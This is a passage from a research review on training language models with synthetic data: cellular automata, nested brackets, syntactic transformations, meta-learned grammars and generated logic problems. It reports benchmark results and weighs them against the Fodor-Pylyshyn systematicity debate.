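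A transformer learns to predict the next token in these sequences. Almost every sequence has its own rule, so memorising rules from other sequences does not help, and the transformer has to work out each rule from the earlier grids in that sequence. Lee and colleagues discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink to less than half their size, because those were too repetitive.

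The table shows perplexity (lower is better), averaged over several seeds, for models with 1.6 billion parameters. Each first phase used 164 million tokens.

| First phase | Web text | Code | Mathematical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 1.92 | 8.11 |
| Cellular automata | 13.82 | 1.84 | 7.70 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 | 1.85 | 7.91 |
| Other web text | 14.69 | 1.89 | 8.14 |

A first phase on other web text did not help with web text or mathematics. This differs from Hu's result, perhaps because Lee and colleagues reset the vectors for individual tokens after the first phase, which erased much of what a model had learned about words. They therefore ran a fairer comparison, where the text models kept these vectors and had a first phase of 1.6 billion tokens, almost ten times as many as the automaton models had. The automaton models still had about 5% lower perplexity and learned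 1.4 times as fast. Training in two phases cannot explain this advantage, so the models must have learned something useful from the automata.

The benefit also remained when models were trained on more text. On educational web pages, perplexity improved by 4% for a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens and by 6% for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 98 billion. On a different, smaller web corpus, the improvement fell from 8.6% at 400 million parameters to 5.8% at 3 billion, so there is no clear trend with model size.

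In the largest run, the improvement in perplexity stayed about the same during training while the saving in tokens grew. The growing saving is less impressive than it sounds, because models learn more slowly later in training and so need more text to close the same gap.

Better prediction led to only small gains on reasoning tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a problem counted as solved if any of a model's 32 attempts was right. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 37.9% with automata and to 37.4% with nested brackets. With one attempt, it rose from 3.8% to 4.4%. Lee and colleagues found no reliable gain on HumanEval, a programming test.

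A third test, BIG-bench Lite, includes syllogisms and logic puzzles. With automata, the average score over four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, the largest gain in the study, but the score with one attempt fell slightly, from 15.4% to 15.0%. The automata may therefore have made the answers more varied without making them more accurate. The average also includes tasks such as fact checking and detecting social bias, so it is weak evidence about logical inference.

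The best artificial data depended on the real data that followed it. More complex automata worked better for web text, and moderately complex ones worked better for code, which is more repetitive. For automata with ten or fifteen states, adding more data stopped helping after a certain point. Anyone using the method would have to match the artificial data to the real data, much as Hu and colleagues had to find the right length for the bracket phase.

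### What the network keeps

If a network learns something from brackets that it later uses for language, the same parts of the network should matter for both. Hu and colleagues tested this by finding the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole network on text and switched off the other half, replacing each head's output with its average.

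The bracket heads did much better on text and BLiMP than random selections of the same number of heads, and better than the heads outside the selection. They did worse than the full network, and the gap was larger for word forms than for syntax. The bracket heads had therefore stayed important, but they may have been serving a different function after the later training. Heads that develop early could remain important because later training builds on them.

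Lee and colleagues also traced most of the benefit to attention. Resetting the attention weights after the automaton phase removed more of the models' advantage than resetting any other part. On web text, keeping the feed-forward weights hurt performance.

Jiang and colleagues found the opposite for natural language. Keeping only the feed-forward weights worked better than keeping only the attention weights, and reduced the amount of web text needed from 55% to 42%. Attention was more useful for code without comments. The two studies used different artificial data and models of different sizes, so it isn't yet clear why they disagree or which weights a model should keep in general.

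Lee and colleagues suggest induction heads as one possible mechanism. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and uses what followed it to predict what comes next. After the automaton phase, networks had 22 times as many heads that could find the earlier occurrence as networks with random weights. But ordinary training on text also produces such heads, so this comparison does not show that models trained on automata end up with more of them than models trained only on text.

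### Practising syntactic transformations

In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, Matthias Lindemann, Alexander Koller and Ivan Titov trained a model on English sentences instead of brackets or automata. Their method, STEP, takes T5, which was already pretrained on ordinary text, and adds this training before fine-tuning.

A parser finds the grammatical relations in 2.1 million sentences from the web. For each sentence, a program creates two transformations by randomly assigning one of 14 operations to each relation. In "Mary saw a cat", for example, "a cat" is the object. One operation moves the object to the front, giving "a cat Mary saw", and another labels it, giving "Mary saw (obj a cat)". The program applies the assigned operations from the bottom of the parse tree to the top.

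T5 receives the sentence and the list of operations, and learns to write the result. It is not given the parse tree, so it must infer which words form the object. During fine-tuning on a real task, adjustable vectors replace the list, and training can tune them to select whichever operations are useful.

The researchers compared STEP with two simpler kinds of pretraining: writing out the parse tree, and applying a single operation throughout the sentence. After fine-tuning on only 100 examples, plain T5 converted 40.2% of active sentences to the passive exactly right. Pretraining on writing trees raised this to 45.0%, pretraining on a single operation to 46.8%, and STEP to 57.9%. Learning to use a sentence's structure therefore helped more than learning to write it down. STEP made no difference to accuracy on a task that involved turning verbs into nouns, such as "may dip" into "the dipping".

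The next table shows percent accuracy on SLOG, which tests structural generalisation in semantic parsing. The models output formulas in the compact format, and the averages are over ten seeds.

| SLOG group | T5 | T5 after writing parse trees | T5 after STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifiers in new positions | 79.5 | 82.8 | 87.5 |
| Gaps in new positions | 81.4 | 86.8 | 47.6 |
| Questions in new contexts | 82.4 | 78.8 | 84.8 |
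| Depth | 71.1 | 72.2 | 79.8 |
| All 17 categories | 77.6 | 78.3 | 79.3 |

The overall gain of 1.7 points combines large gains and large losses. STEP improved accuracy on modifiers and depth, including centre embedding, although the researchers found no sign of centre embedding at depth two or more in the pretraining sentences. But accuracy on gaps, such as questions about an indirect object, fell by 34 points and varied widely between seeds. Pretraining on a single operation caused a similar fall, while pretraining on parse trees did not.

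This is better evidence of a change in what the model learns than the savings from pre-pretraining are. All the models were fine-tuned on the same examples, but the extra phase changed how they handled structures missing from those examples. It improved some kinds of structural generalisation and made at least one much worse.

STEP also raised accuracy from 32.0% to 38.4% on flight questions that combined more conditions than any in the fine-tuning data. On questions that resembled the fine-tuning data, accuracy fell slightly, from 85.5% to 84.2%. A specialised parser averaged 41.4%, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points, on the questions with more conditions.

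The researchers found attention heads that looked up the operation for a word's grammatical role. After the model was fine-tuned on new artificial transformations, blocking the relevant heads cut accuracy by 30 points on average, while blocking other heads of the same type cut it by less than one point. Blocking the look-up heads also harmed performance on passives, but had no special effect on turning verbs into nouns, a task where STEP had not helped. The model seems to benefit when it can reuse an operation it has already been trained on.

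### Constructions that children rarely hear

Linguists have long argued that children hear too few examples to learn certain rules from speech alone, so they must be born with a bias towards the right ones. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, built a test called PoSH-Bench around it, and used the test to compare bracket pretraining directly with other remedies. It has nine categories of 500 minimal pairs, covering four constructions:

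| Construction | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Reflexives | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

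An island is a part of a sentence, such as "after seeing Jack", that a question word cannot refer into.

The training texts contain 10, 30, 50 or 100 million words of transcribed speech, subtitles, children's stories and other simple writing. A child hears roughly 10 to 50 million words by the age of five. Yang and colleagues also made versions of the three smaller texts without the sentences that most directly demonstrate the rules for questions and reflexives. These sentences make up only about 0.2% of the text for questions and 0.07% for reflexives.

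The experiments used ordinary transformers, trained with three seeds per setting, and older models that use only sequences of up to five words. The 10-million-word results in this table come from models trained on the filtered text. GPT-2 was trained on far more text, about 40 gigabytes. Scores are percentages, and guessing gives 50.

| Construction | Five-word model, 10M words | Transformer, 10M words | Transformer, 100M words | GPT-2 |
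|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 60.7 | 55.7 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Islands | 58.3 | 68.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Reflexives | 45.3 | 52.8 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| "Wanna" | 77.4 | 77.7 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

After training on 10 million words, the transformers scored above chance on all four constructions, even without direct evidence. Yang and colleagues think this challenges the idea that such learning requires innate grammar. However, the five-word model did better on questions and equally well on "wanna", so those two scores are poor evidence that the transformers had learned structural rules, though the island scores are stronger evidence.

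More text helped with questions only when the amount was far beyond what a child hears. At 100 million words, the transformers scored 91.1% on reflexive pairs like the one in the table, but only 55.1% when the subject was more complicated, as in "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", so the average for reflexives is misleading. Complex subjects also cause trouble in semantic parsing.

Putting the direct evidence back made no consistent difference. The transformers trained on 10 million words scored 55.0% on questions with it and 55.7% without it. Ahuja's networks had learned the main-clause rule perfectly once they received direct evidence, but it made up about 9% of their examples. Here it made up only a few sentences in a thousand, which was apparently too little.

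GPT-5.4, a large OpenAI model tested for reference, scored between 91.6% and 100% on the nine categories, which confirms that the pairs are clear enough to judge. But GPT-5.4 was asked which sentence was grammatical, while the small models were tested by comparing the probabilities they gave the two sentences. GPT-5.4's training was also not limited to child-sized, filtered text, so its scores do not show how much text a model needs.

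In the comparison of remedies, all the models had about 30 million parameters and trained on the filtered 10 million words for ten passes, with three seeds each. One model began with 2,000 steps of k-Shuffle Dyck. Another was a Tree-Planted Transformer, which learns from parse trees to attend to grammatically related words. A third had a recency bias that imitates a young child's limited memory by making distant words harder to attend to. It computes attention weights as

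softmax(qᵢKᵀ + rᵗbᵢ), with bᵢ = (−(i − 1), …, −1, 0),

where qᵢ is the query at word i, t counts the passes through the data and r is 0.6. The penalty grows with distance but shrinks by 40% after each pass, so it has almost gone by the end of training. A fourth model combined the brackets with the recency bias.

On BLiMP and two other broad tests of grammar, the Tree-Planted Transformer consistently did best, followed by the models with a recency bias. On PoSH-Bench the differences were much smaller and less consistent. Tree supervision helped somewhat with questions and reflexives but not with islands, where brackets combined with the recency bias did help. No remedy improved performance on all four constructions, so a higher average on broad grammar tests does not reliably show that a model has learned these rarer rules.

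The comparison is not entirely even, because the Tree-Planted Transformer was trained with help from a parser and on single sentences, while the bracket and recency models trained on longer stretches of text. The bracket phase may also have been too long for so small a corpus. The listed settings give it about 33 million tokens, as in Hu's best result, but Hu's models then trained on 665 million tokens of text, while these had only about 15 million, repeated ten times. Yang and colleagues tried the remedies at only one corpus size, so how the remedies would affect models trained on more text is unknown.

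## Training on many small grammars

Training a network on thousands of tiny invented languages is more direct than training it on strings of brackets, because the network practises the task it will be tested on, which is working out new rules from a few examples and combining them. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reported that a small transformer trained in this way matched people on a test of compositional generalisation. The paper presented this result as an answer to a well-known 1988 argument against neural networks as models of the mind. Later tests found that the network does well mainly on the lengths and kinds of rule it has practised most, and that it can fail to combine two rules even when it gets each part of the problem right.

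### What an architecture guarantees

In the 1980s many psychologists began to model the mind with neural networks, an approach called connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, objected to it in four steps:

1. Mental abilities come in clusters. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", and anyone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q". This property is systematicity.
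2. It is no accident. Someone who memorises a phrase book can know one of the two sentences without the other, but native speakers never know their language in this patchy way. A theory of the mind has to explain why.
3. Symbols explain it. Suppose a mind builds the thought from separate symbols for John, the girl and loving, using rules that apply to any symbols of the right type. A mind that can form one of the thoughts then has everything it needs to form the other.
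4. Connectionist networks do not explain it. A network may represent each thought with a unit that has no parts. It can then have a unit for the first thought and none for the second, and nothing in its design rules this out.

The argument is about what an architecture guarantees, so a single network that behaves systematically does not refute it. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that an engineer could choose to build only networks that have both units. They would still ask what mechanism ensures that every mind turns out this way, and symbolic structure is the only one they know of. They also accept that the brain may be a network that implements a symbol system. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If connectionists cannot explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by implementing a symbol system, it is not an alternative to symbols.

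The fourth step is the most disputed. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had made numerous attempts to build networks with structured representations, such as Smolensky's tensor products, which bind each value to a role. Transformers also have separate parts, since they compute a separate vector for every token. But a network can have separate parts without having rules that apply to all of them. Fodor and McLaughlin (1990) set a stricter requirement, arguing that systematicity must follow from a theory as a matter of natural law. Hadley doubted that any connectionist system of the time could meet it.

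Symbol systems do not strictly guarantee systematicity either. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) acknowledges that someone could write a symbolic grammar in which a particular name may only be the subject. But such a grammar needs an extra restriction, whereas a network can have the same gap without one. Symbol systems therefore provide systematicity by default, which is weaker than a guarantee but still more than Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network could offer.

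### A new language in every episode

Lake and Baroni call their method meta-learning for compositionality. Meta-learning means learning how to learn. The training data consist of episodes, each with its own hidden grammar for translating made-up words into coloured circles. The network reads 14 study examples together with a new instruction, the query, and has to produce the right circles. This is the grammar they kept for the final test:

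| Words | Hidden rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | Each stands for one colour | dax → red |
| fep | Repeat the colour before it three times | dax fep → red red red |
| blicket | Put the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it | wif blicket dax → green red green |
| kiki | Swap what comes before it with what comes after it | dax kiki lug → blue red |

Take the query "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The study examples include combinations of functions, which show that "kiki" applies last. The solution therefore has three steps:

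1. "Wif blicket dax" gives green red green.
2. "Lug" gives blue.
3. "Kiki" puts the second result before the first, giving blue green red green.

The word "zup" appears in the study examples only by itself, so a query such as "zup fep" tests whether the network can use a word in a new position.

In the next episode "dax" may stand for a different colour, or "lug" may be a function. Memorising meanings is useless, so the network has to get them from the study examples each time. Training adjusts its weights θ to maximise

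p_θ(answer | study examples, query)

over 100,000 episodes, each with four colour words, three function words and ten queries. The network is an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million parameters.

The network's weights stay fixed during testing, so it learns anything it does about a new grammar by processing the examples, much as a large language model does with examples in a prompt. In other kinds of meta-learning, the weights change again for each new task. Goodale and Mascarenhas therefore think this method is better described as a form of pretraining.

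### How the network compared with people

Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people recruited online, who got 80.7% of the answers exactly right. The network got 82.4% right when it sampled its answers according to their probabilities. On queries that needed longer answers than any in the study examples, people got 72.5% right and the network 77.8%. When the network always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs got everything right.

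The network succeeded because it was trained on other grammars. Networks of the same design trained only on the 14 study examples scored 0% in all ten runs. Pretraining such a network on all the other grammars, but without showing it the study examples alongside each query, did not raise its accuracy. Apparently the network has to be trained to use study examples when answering queries, and more data of the same kind is not enough.

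The resemblance to people is less impressive than it looks from the scores, because Lake and Baroni trained for it. People often translated each word as a single colour, even when the word was a function, or mixed up the two sides of a function. The researchers replaced 20% of the training answers with these kinds of mistakes to match the human error rate. They also trained a version on grammatically correct answers with only a little random noise, and that version is the better test of whether the method teaches rules.

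The method also did well on established benchmarks, but only on lexical generalisation. On SCAN commands, the error rate for new uses of "jump" fell from 99.27% to 0.22%. On the 18 lexical categories of COGS, it fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. Lake and Baroni created the training episodes by shuffling the meanings of words within classes such as common nouns, so they had to supply the classes in advance. On longer SCAN sequences and the three structural categories of COGS, the network got every answer wrong.

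They say the network can answer queries that differ from the study examples, as long as the whole episode resembles those in training. They do not expect it to generalise in ways it was not trained to.

### Small changes to familiar grammars

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) examined the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. They found that, ignoring the arbitrary choice of words and colours, 179 of the episodes used a combination of function rules that had also occurred in training. A network can therefore do well on most of these episodes by attaching new labels to familiar grammars.

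Woydt and colleagues also had a released network answer every query ten times. In the three worst episodes, only 41%, 52% and 54% of its answers were correct. In the worst one, it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice". This is weak evidence of a general failure, partly because these were the worst of 200 episodes. In addition, the only study example containing the word for "twice" also contained the word for "thrice", so people might well find that episode difficult too.

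Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network more thoroughly. They used the version trained on correct answers, kept the grammar in the table above, and generated 100 random query patterns. They tested each pattern with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 patterns correctly under every assignment, 24 under some, and 25 under none.

Some of the queries the network failed on were very similar to ones it could answer. For example, it could answer "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", but often made errors when the first word was changed to "dax". With the study examples in a fixed order, it gave the intended answer to the changed query for only 46% of the assignments. Shuffling the examples raised this to 64%. Counting answers based on another possible grouping of the words as correct raises these scores to only 70% and 86%.

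Accuracy on the changed query also depended on the colours. With the examples in a fixed order, it was 62% when "zup" stood for green and 16% when "zup" stood for yellow. The colours are arbitrary labels, so they should not affect a network that applies the rules.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the number of times that "fep" repeats a colour. The function rules in training produced between two and eight circles from single colours. The network could not learn to repeat a colour nine times or to produce it just once. A new network trained without any rules of length four could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although it had trained on shorter and longer rules. The failures are therefore not limited to lengths outside the training range.

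### Right about the parts, wrong about the whole

In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained their own copy of the transformer and varied the queries and grammars one property at a time. The table shows the main results.

| Test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Validation queries | 95.2 |
| Queries of two words | 98.4 |
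| Queries of eight words, the longest in training | 64.5 |
| Queries of nine words | 16.3 |
| Functions that leave a single colour unchanged | 0 |
| Chains of three functions in which two rules alternate | 0 to 2.6 |

The high validation score is mostly due to easy queries. On queries whose main function joins two strings of any length, as "kiki" does, the network scored only 74.0%. A larger network would probably not do much better. Widening the network's vectors from 32 to 128 numbers raised validation accuracy from 22.1% to 93.4%, but doubling the width to 256 added only about two points.

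Accuracy fell steadily as queries grew from two to eight words, although all these lengths occurred in training. Longer queries were rarer in training, where 69.3% of queries had two to four words. Accuracy also depended on how the query was divided. In seven-word queries with a rule like "kiki", it was 74% to 78% when one side had a single word and 36% to 51% when both sides had several.

Adding study examples could even lower a network's score. A network trained with 15 study examples scored 88% with 25 and 41% with 40. More correct examples should make a grammar easier to work out, but they also make the input less like the inputs used in training.

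Willkomm and colleagues tested such a network on two kinds of new rule, which the study examples demonstrated equally often. For the first kind, they took 19 patterns of seven circles that had occurred in training only with other kinds of function, and assigned them to functions that stand between two single colours. The network scored 95% on these, against 96% on familiar pairings. It may not have needed to learn anything new, because the study examples looked just like examples of rules it had practised. For the second kind, they changed something that every training grammar had in common, such as the position of the function word, and accuracy fell to between 13% and 45%.

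Some of the low scores reflect a more basic failure to copy the study examples correctly. But the network also did badly where copying worked. In one test, the examples together implied that "dax" meant blue followed by yellow. The network reproduced all the examples but answered "dax" with a single colour, as every colour word in training had required.

The most damaging result involves no unfamiliar rules or lengths. Willkomm and colleagues used one function that swaps its two sides and another that keeps them in order. With these functions written as "swap" and "keep", a typical query is

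dax swap wif keep lug swap zup.

In this grammar "keep" applies before "swap", so it first joins green and blue, and the two swaps then give yellow green blue red. The network got none of these queries right. It usually answered as if all three functions were "swap", which gives yellow blue green red. In the opposite case, with two "keeps" around a "swap" that applies first, it got 2.6% right.

The study examples showed both ways of combining two functions, and the researchers checked that the examples allowed only one answer to each query. Query length did not explain the failures either, because the network answered every query with three "swaps" correctly. When the researchers split failed queries into an inner expression and an outer step, the network answered both parts correctly in 98.8% of cases for the first kind of chain and in every case for the second.

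Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that minds do not have such gaps. Lake and Baroni's caveat about unfamiliar episodes does not cover this gap, because the rules and lengths were all familiar. Willkomm and colleagues trained each of their own networks only once, but the version that Lake and Baroni had trained on correct answers failed in the same way, so neither an unlucky run nor deliberate errors in the training data can explain the result.

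### Is practice a legitimate source of systematicity?

People make mistakes too, and nobody has tested them on the alternating chains or the unusual rules. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people would easily learn to repeat a colour four times after seeing it repeated other numbers of times, but they did not check this. If people failed on the same queries, the network would be a better model of human behaviour than its critics think.

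However, the fact that people make errors too would not make the network's answers more accurate. Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that imitating people's behaviour, including their mistakes, does not show what kind of system produces that behaviour. A person may understand a rule and misapply it through inattention. The network's defenders could explain its errors the same way only if they showed that it had learned the rule.

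Irie and Lake (2024) offer a stronger defence in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*. They argue that ordinary training does little to reward the skills that critics find missing. For example, networks that learn one task after another tend to forget the earlier ones, but the usual training objective doesn't reward remembering them. When researchers rewarded remembering directly, a network learned a standard series of image tasks without the usual forgetting. On this view, systematic compositional skill also needs direct practice.

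People may also need such practice. Children get better at learning words as they grow, and Irie and Lake cite evidence that pre-school children can combine functions in ways that infants apparently cannot. Ordinary text offers similar practice whenever it introduces a new term and then uses it in new combinations. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that meta-learning or, in large language models, training on text can enable networks to learn from examples in their input how to combine new concepts, even where ordinary training of the weights fails.

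If human systematicity also comes from practice, it is unfair to demand that a network's architecture guarantee it from the start. Training could then be the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, because it penalises gaps in systematicity. But it penalises only the gaps that appear in training episodes, and the alternating chains show that gaps can remain even among familiar rules. Huang and colleagues' theorem comes closer to a guarantee, but only for an idealised learner.

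It is also unclear whether realistic experience provides enough practice. Lake and Baroni say that children do not learn by working through thousands of related grammars, and Irie and Lake know of no successful meta-learning model trained on the kind and amount of experience a child has. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that GPT-4 scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task despite having processed so much text. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is a poor guide to what current models have learned from text.

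### Too narrow a range, or no rule?

The network may have failed because it practised on too few kinds of grammar, and more variety could then give it a general skill. Irie and Lake suggest something like this when they propose training larger models on more varied problems. Or it may have learned only to put new words into familiar patterns, as the coverage principle would predict. In that case, more variety would only teach it more patterns.

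If a network handled alternating chains after training on them, this would show only that it had learned one more pattern. Willkomm and colleagues propose testing whether wider training removes the failure or only moves it to other patterns. A good version of this experiment would greatly increase the variety of rules and the number of chains in training, but withhold every chain in which two particular kinds of function alternate. It would then test the network on the withheld chains and, separately, on their parts.

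If the network solved these chains, including ones longer than any in training, the original range was probably too narrow. If it solved every kind of chain it had practised but failed on the withheld kinds, despite getting their parts right, it would not have learned a general way of combining rules. The comparison needs several seeds and a control network trained the same amount on the original range. Testing people on the same queries would show whether the standard is realistic.

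The existing evidence favours the second interpretation. The network trained without rules of length four is a small version of this experiment, and it did not generalise to that length. Willkomm and colleagues also cite a study of visual puzzles in which removing two-step combinations from meta-training cut accuracy on three-step ones from 87% to 21%. But both experiments removed part of a limited range of tasks, and neither tested a much wider range. Training on more tasks did help Redhardt and colleagues' networks with new combinations, but those tasks did not involve chains of steps.

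## Training on artificial logic problems

A program can generate any number of logic problems for models to practise inference on, and can check every answer. But the way it builds the problems also leaves clues to the answers, and a model can learn those clues instead of the logic. Training on such problems has raised large models' scores on other logic tests by about nine points. There is less evidence that it lets models follow proofs longer than those they trained on.

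### Counting rules instead of applying them

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied small puzzles they called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle has facts ("Alice is kind"), rules ("if Alice is kind and calm, she is rich") and a query ("Is Alice rich?"). The answer is yes if the facts and rules prove the query. All the sentences follow one template, and the puzzles need at most six steps of reasoning.

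BERT can represent a perfect solver for these puzzles. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that the first layer reads the puzzle and the later layers apply the rules, one step per layer. With 12 layers, this network solved every puzzle up to ten steps deep.

They then trained ordinary BERT models on puzzles generated in two ways. "Rules first" means drawing facts and rules at random and then working out the answer. "Answers first" means deciding which adjectives are true of Alice and then drawing facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic puzzle, so a model that had learned the logic would do equally well on both. The table shows accuracy in percent.

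| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on both kinds of puzzle together did not solve the problem. The resulting model scored 95.6% at depth 6 on the mixture, but only 55.2% on answers-first puzzles that Zhang and colleagues had altered slightly to allow more alternative proofs.

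One clue is the number of rules. Suppose the only adjectives are "kind", "calm" and "rich", Alice is kind, and the query is whether she is rich. There are six possible rules of the form "if X, then Y". A single random rule gives the answer yes only if it is "if kind, then rich", which has a chance of one in six. Two rules can also prove the query by way of "calm", and each further rule makes a proof more likely:

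| Number of different rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% |

If puzzles with one, two, three and four rules are equally common, a model that answers yes only when a puzzle has three or more rules will be right 74% of the time without reading any of them. This link between the number of rules and the answer is hard to avoid, because an extra rule can create a proof but never destroys one. The answer was yes in 93% of the rules-first puzzles with 80 rules.

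To test whether BERT used this clue, Zhang and colleagues made yes and no equally common for every number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the original rules-first model scored 95.5% on ordinary puzzles and 88.3% on the balanced ones, so it had relied on the clue to some extent. Training on balanced puzzles raised accuracy on answers-first puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%, but most of the gap remained. Other clues remain, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules, and removing several at once would require generating far more puzzles.

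The failures are striking because the wording and range of depths were the same in training and testing. However, Zhang and colleagues did not compare random seeds, and BERT is small by current standards.

### Proofs built from axioms

Early training corpora also used very few rules of inference. RuleTaker, a 2020 collection of problems much like SimpleLogic, has two, both of the "if … then" kind. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) instead builds proofs from the axioms of first-order logic, a small set of basic steps. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that chains of these steps can reproduce every valid rule. For example, to get "if A, then C" from "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", one assumes A, derives B and then derives C.

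In the FLD corpus, a program fills each proof with random content, such as "If the hamburger runs, Peter answers", so general knowledge does not help. The program also adds distractors, which are statements that resemble the useful ones but are not used in the proof. If the proof needs "if A and B, then C", a distractor might be "if A and C, then B".

The researchers trained T5 on one version of the corpus, fine-tuned it on 300 examples of another and counted how often it got both the answer and the proof right. On problems with distractors, a model first trained without them scored 56.7% and one first trained with them scored 66.8%. More varied wording made almost no difference, probably because T5 had already learned the usual paraphrases from ordinary text.

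Deeper proofs were much harder. After training on proofs up to depth 3, T5 got 18.9% right at depth 3 and 1.4% at depth 4. Training on proofs up to depth 8 raised the depth 4 score to only 7.5%, and scores were still close to zero from depth 6 onwards. But with only the two "if … then" rules, a model trained to depth 3 scored 36.1% at depth 8, nearly as much as one trained to depth 8. Morishita and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of possible proofs. Two choices at each of eight levels give 256 combinations, whereas ten choices give 100 million. These results don't strictly test generalisation to new depths, because the 300 fine-tuning examples came from the deeper corpus.

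A larger corpus, FLD×2, followed a year later. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, designed it around four principles:

- **Unknown facts.** Random content from about 100,000 words keeps the model from tying a rule to particular topics.
- **Insufficient premises.** Some distractors are near misses, such as "if A and B, then C" when only A is known. They teach the model when a conclusion does not follow.
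- **Varied rules.** The proofs use about 50 rules and have one to eight steps.
- **Varied wording.** Each formula can appear in dozens of forms.

They trained Llama 3.1 on 100,000 of these problems and tested it on 31 outside benchmarks. The table shows average scores in percent.

| Benchmarks | 8B, before | 8B, after | 70B, before | 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 42.8 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 66.1 |
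| Mathematics | 39.6 | 43.2 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Computer code | 35.4 | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 65.4 | 70.7 | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| Other | 60.7 | 61.5 | 67.7 | 68.5 |

Extra training alone does not explain these gains. The same procedure raised the smaller model's overall average by 4.1 points with FLD×2 but only 0.2 points with PARARULE-Plus, a corpus with two rules and a tiny vocabulary. The older FLD corpus raised it by 4.0 points, so the new features in FLD×2 added almost nothing on average.

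The researchers removed the principles one at a time to see which mattered. Using a tiny vocabulary or uniform wording made no difference on the logic benchmarks. Removing the distractors lowered scores by 2.3 points, reducing the rules to two lowered them by 1.8, and limiting every proof to a single step lowered them by only 0.7, out of a total gain of 9.4. The models had therefore mostly become better at individual inferences, and these benchmarks provide little evidence that they could also build longer proofs.

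The training also risked making models forget real facts, because random ones can displace them. Models scored lower than before the training unless the researchers kept the weights close to their original values. The outside benchmarks do test new wording, but the researchers did not break the results down by depth, and their main results do not show how much scores varied between random seeds.

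### How many steps a problem needs

A problem generated from a five-step proof may not require those five steps. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, count the steps that appear in every proof under a stated set of rules. Suppose a problem gives A and the five links from "if A, then B" to "if E, then F", and the goal is to prove F. The obvious proof follows the links in order. If the rules also allow merging two links into one, there are 42 ways to reach F, and no step appears in all of them.

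FLD×2 problems labelled as depth 5 averaged 2.1 unavoidable steps, although their shortest proofs averaged 3.1. Depth-5 problems in ProofWriter, an older corpus related to RuleTaker, averaged 4.7 unavoidable steps. Depth labels can therefore overstate how much multi-step reasoning a model has practised.

Juran and colleagues tested whether training on problems whose steps are all necessary helps. They fine-tuned small Qwen3 models to decide whether a statement follows from the premises, contradicts them or does neither. At first, problems with more unavoidable steps seemed to work better, by 11 points on one test. But in those problems, the generator had made statements containing "not" more likely to be contradictions. The models could therefore learn to answer from that word, which is the same kind of clue as in SimpleLogic. After balancing the data, the researchers found no clear difference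 on any test across 14 seeds.

The mix of depths mattered more. A model trained only on deep problems answered "neither" for half of the FLD×2 problems that had a proof or a disproof. Adding short proofs prevented this in three model families. Models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, tested with seven seeds per setting, also did better on unfamiliar benchmarks when trained on mixtures of several kinds of problem than on FLD×2-style data. Much of that advantage came from the variety, since the FLD×2-style data lacked one kind of problem.

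Whichever mixture they were trained on, models still answered that a conclusion followed after the researchers removed a premise that the proof needed. A model that applied the rules would not do this, so this is strong evidence that the training had not taught valid inference. However, the models had to answer immediately, and writing out a proof first might reduce such errors.

### Puzzles with automatic checking

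In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own solutions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The model can reason step by step, and nobody has to supply worked examples.

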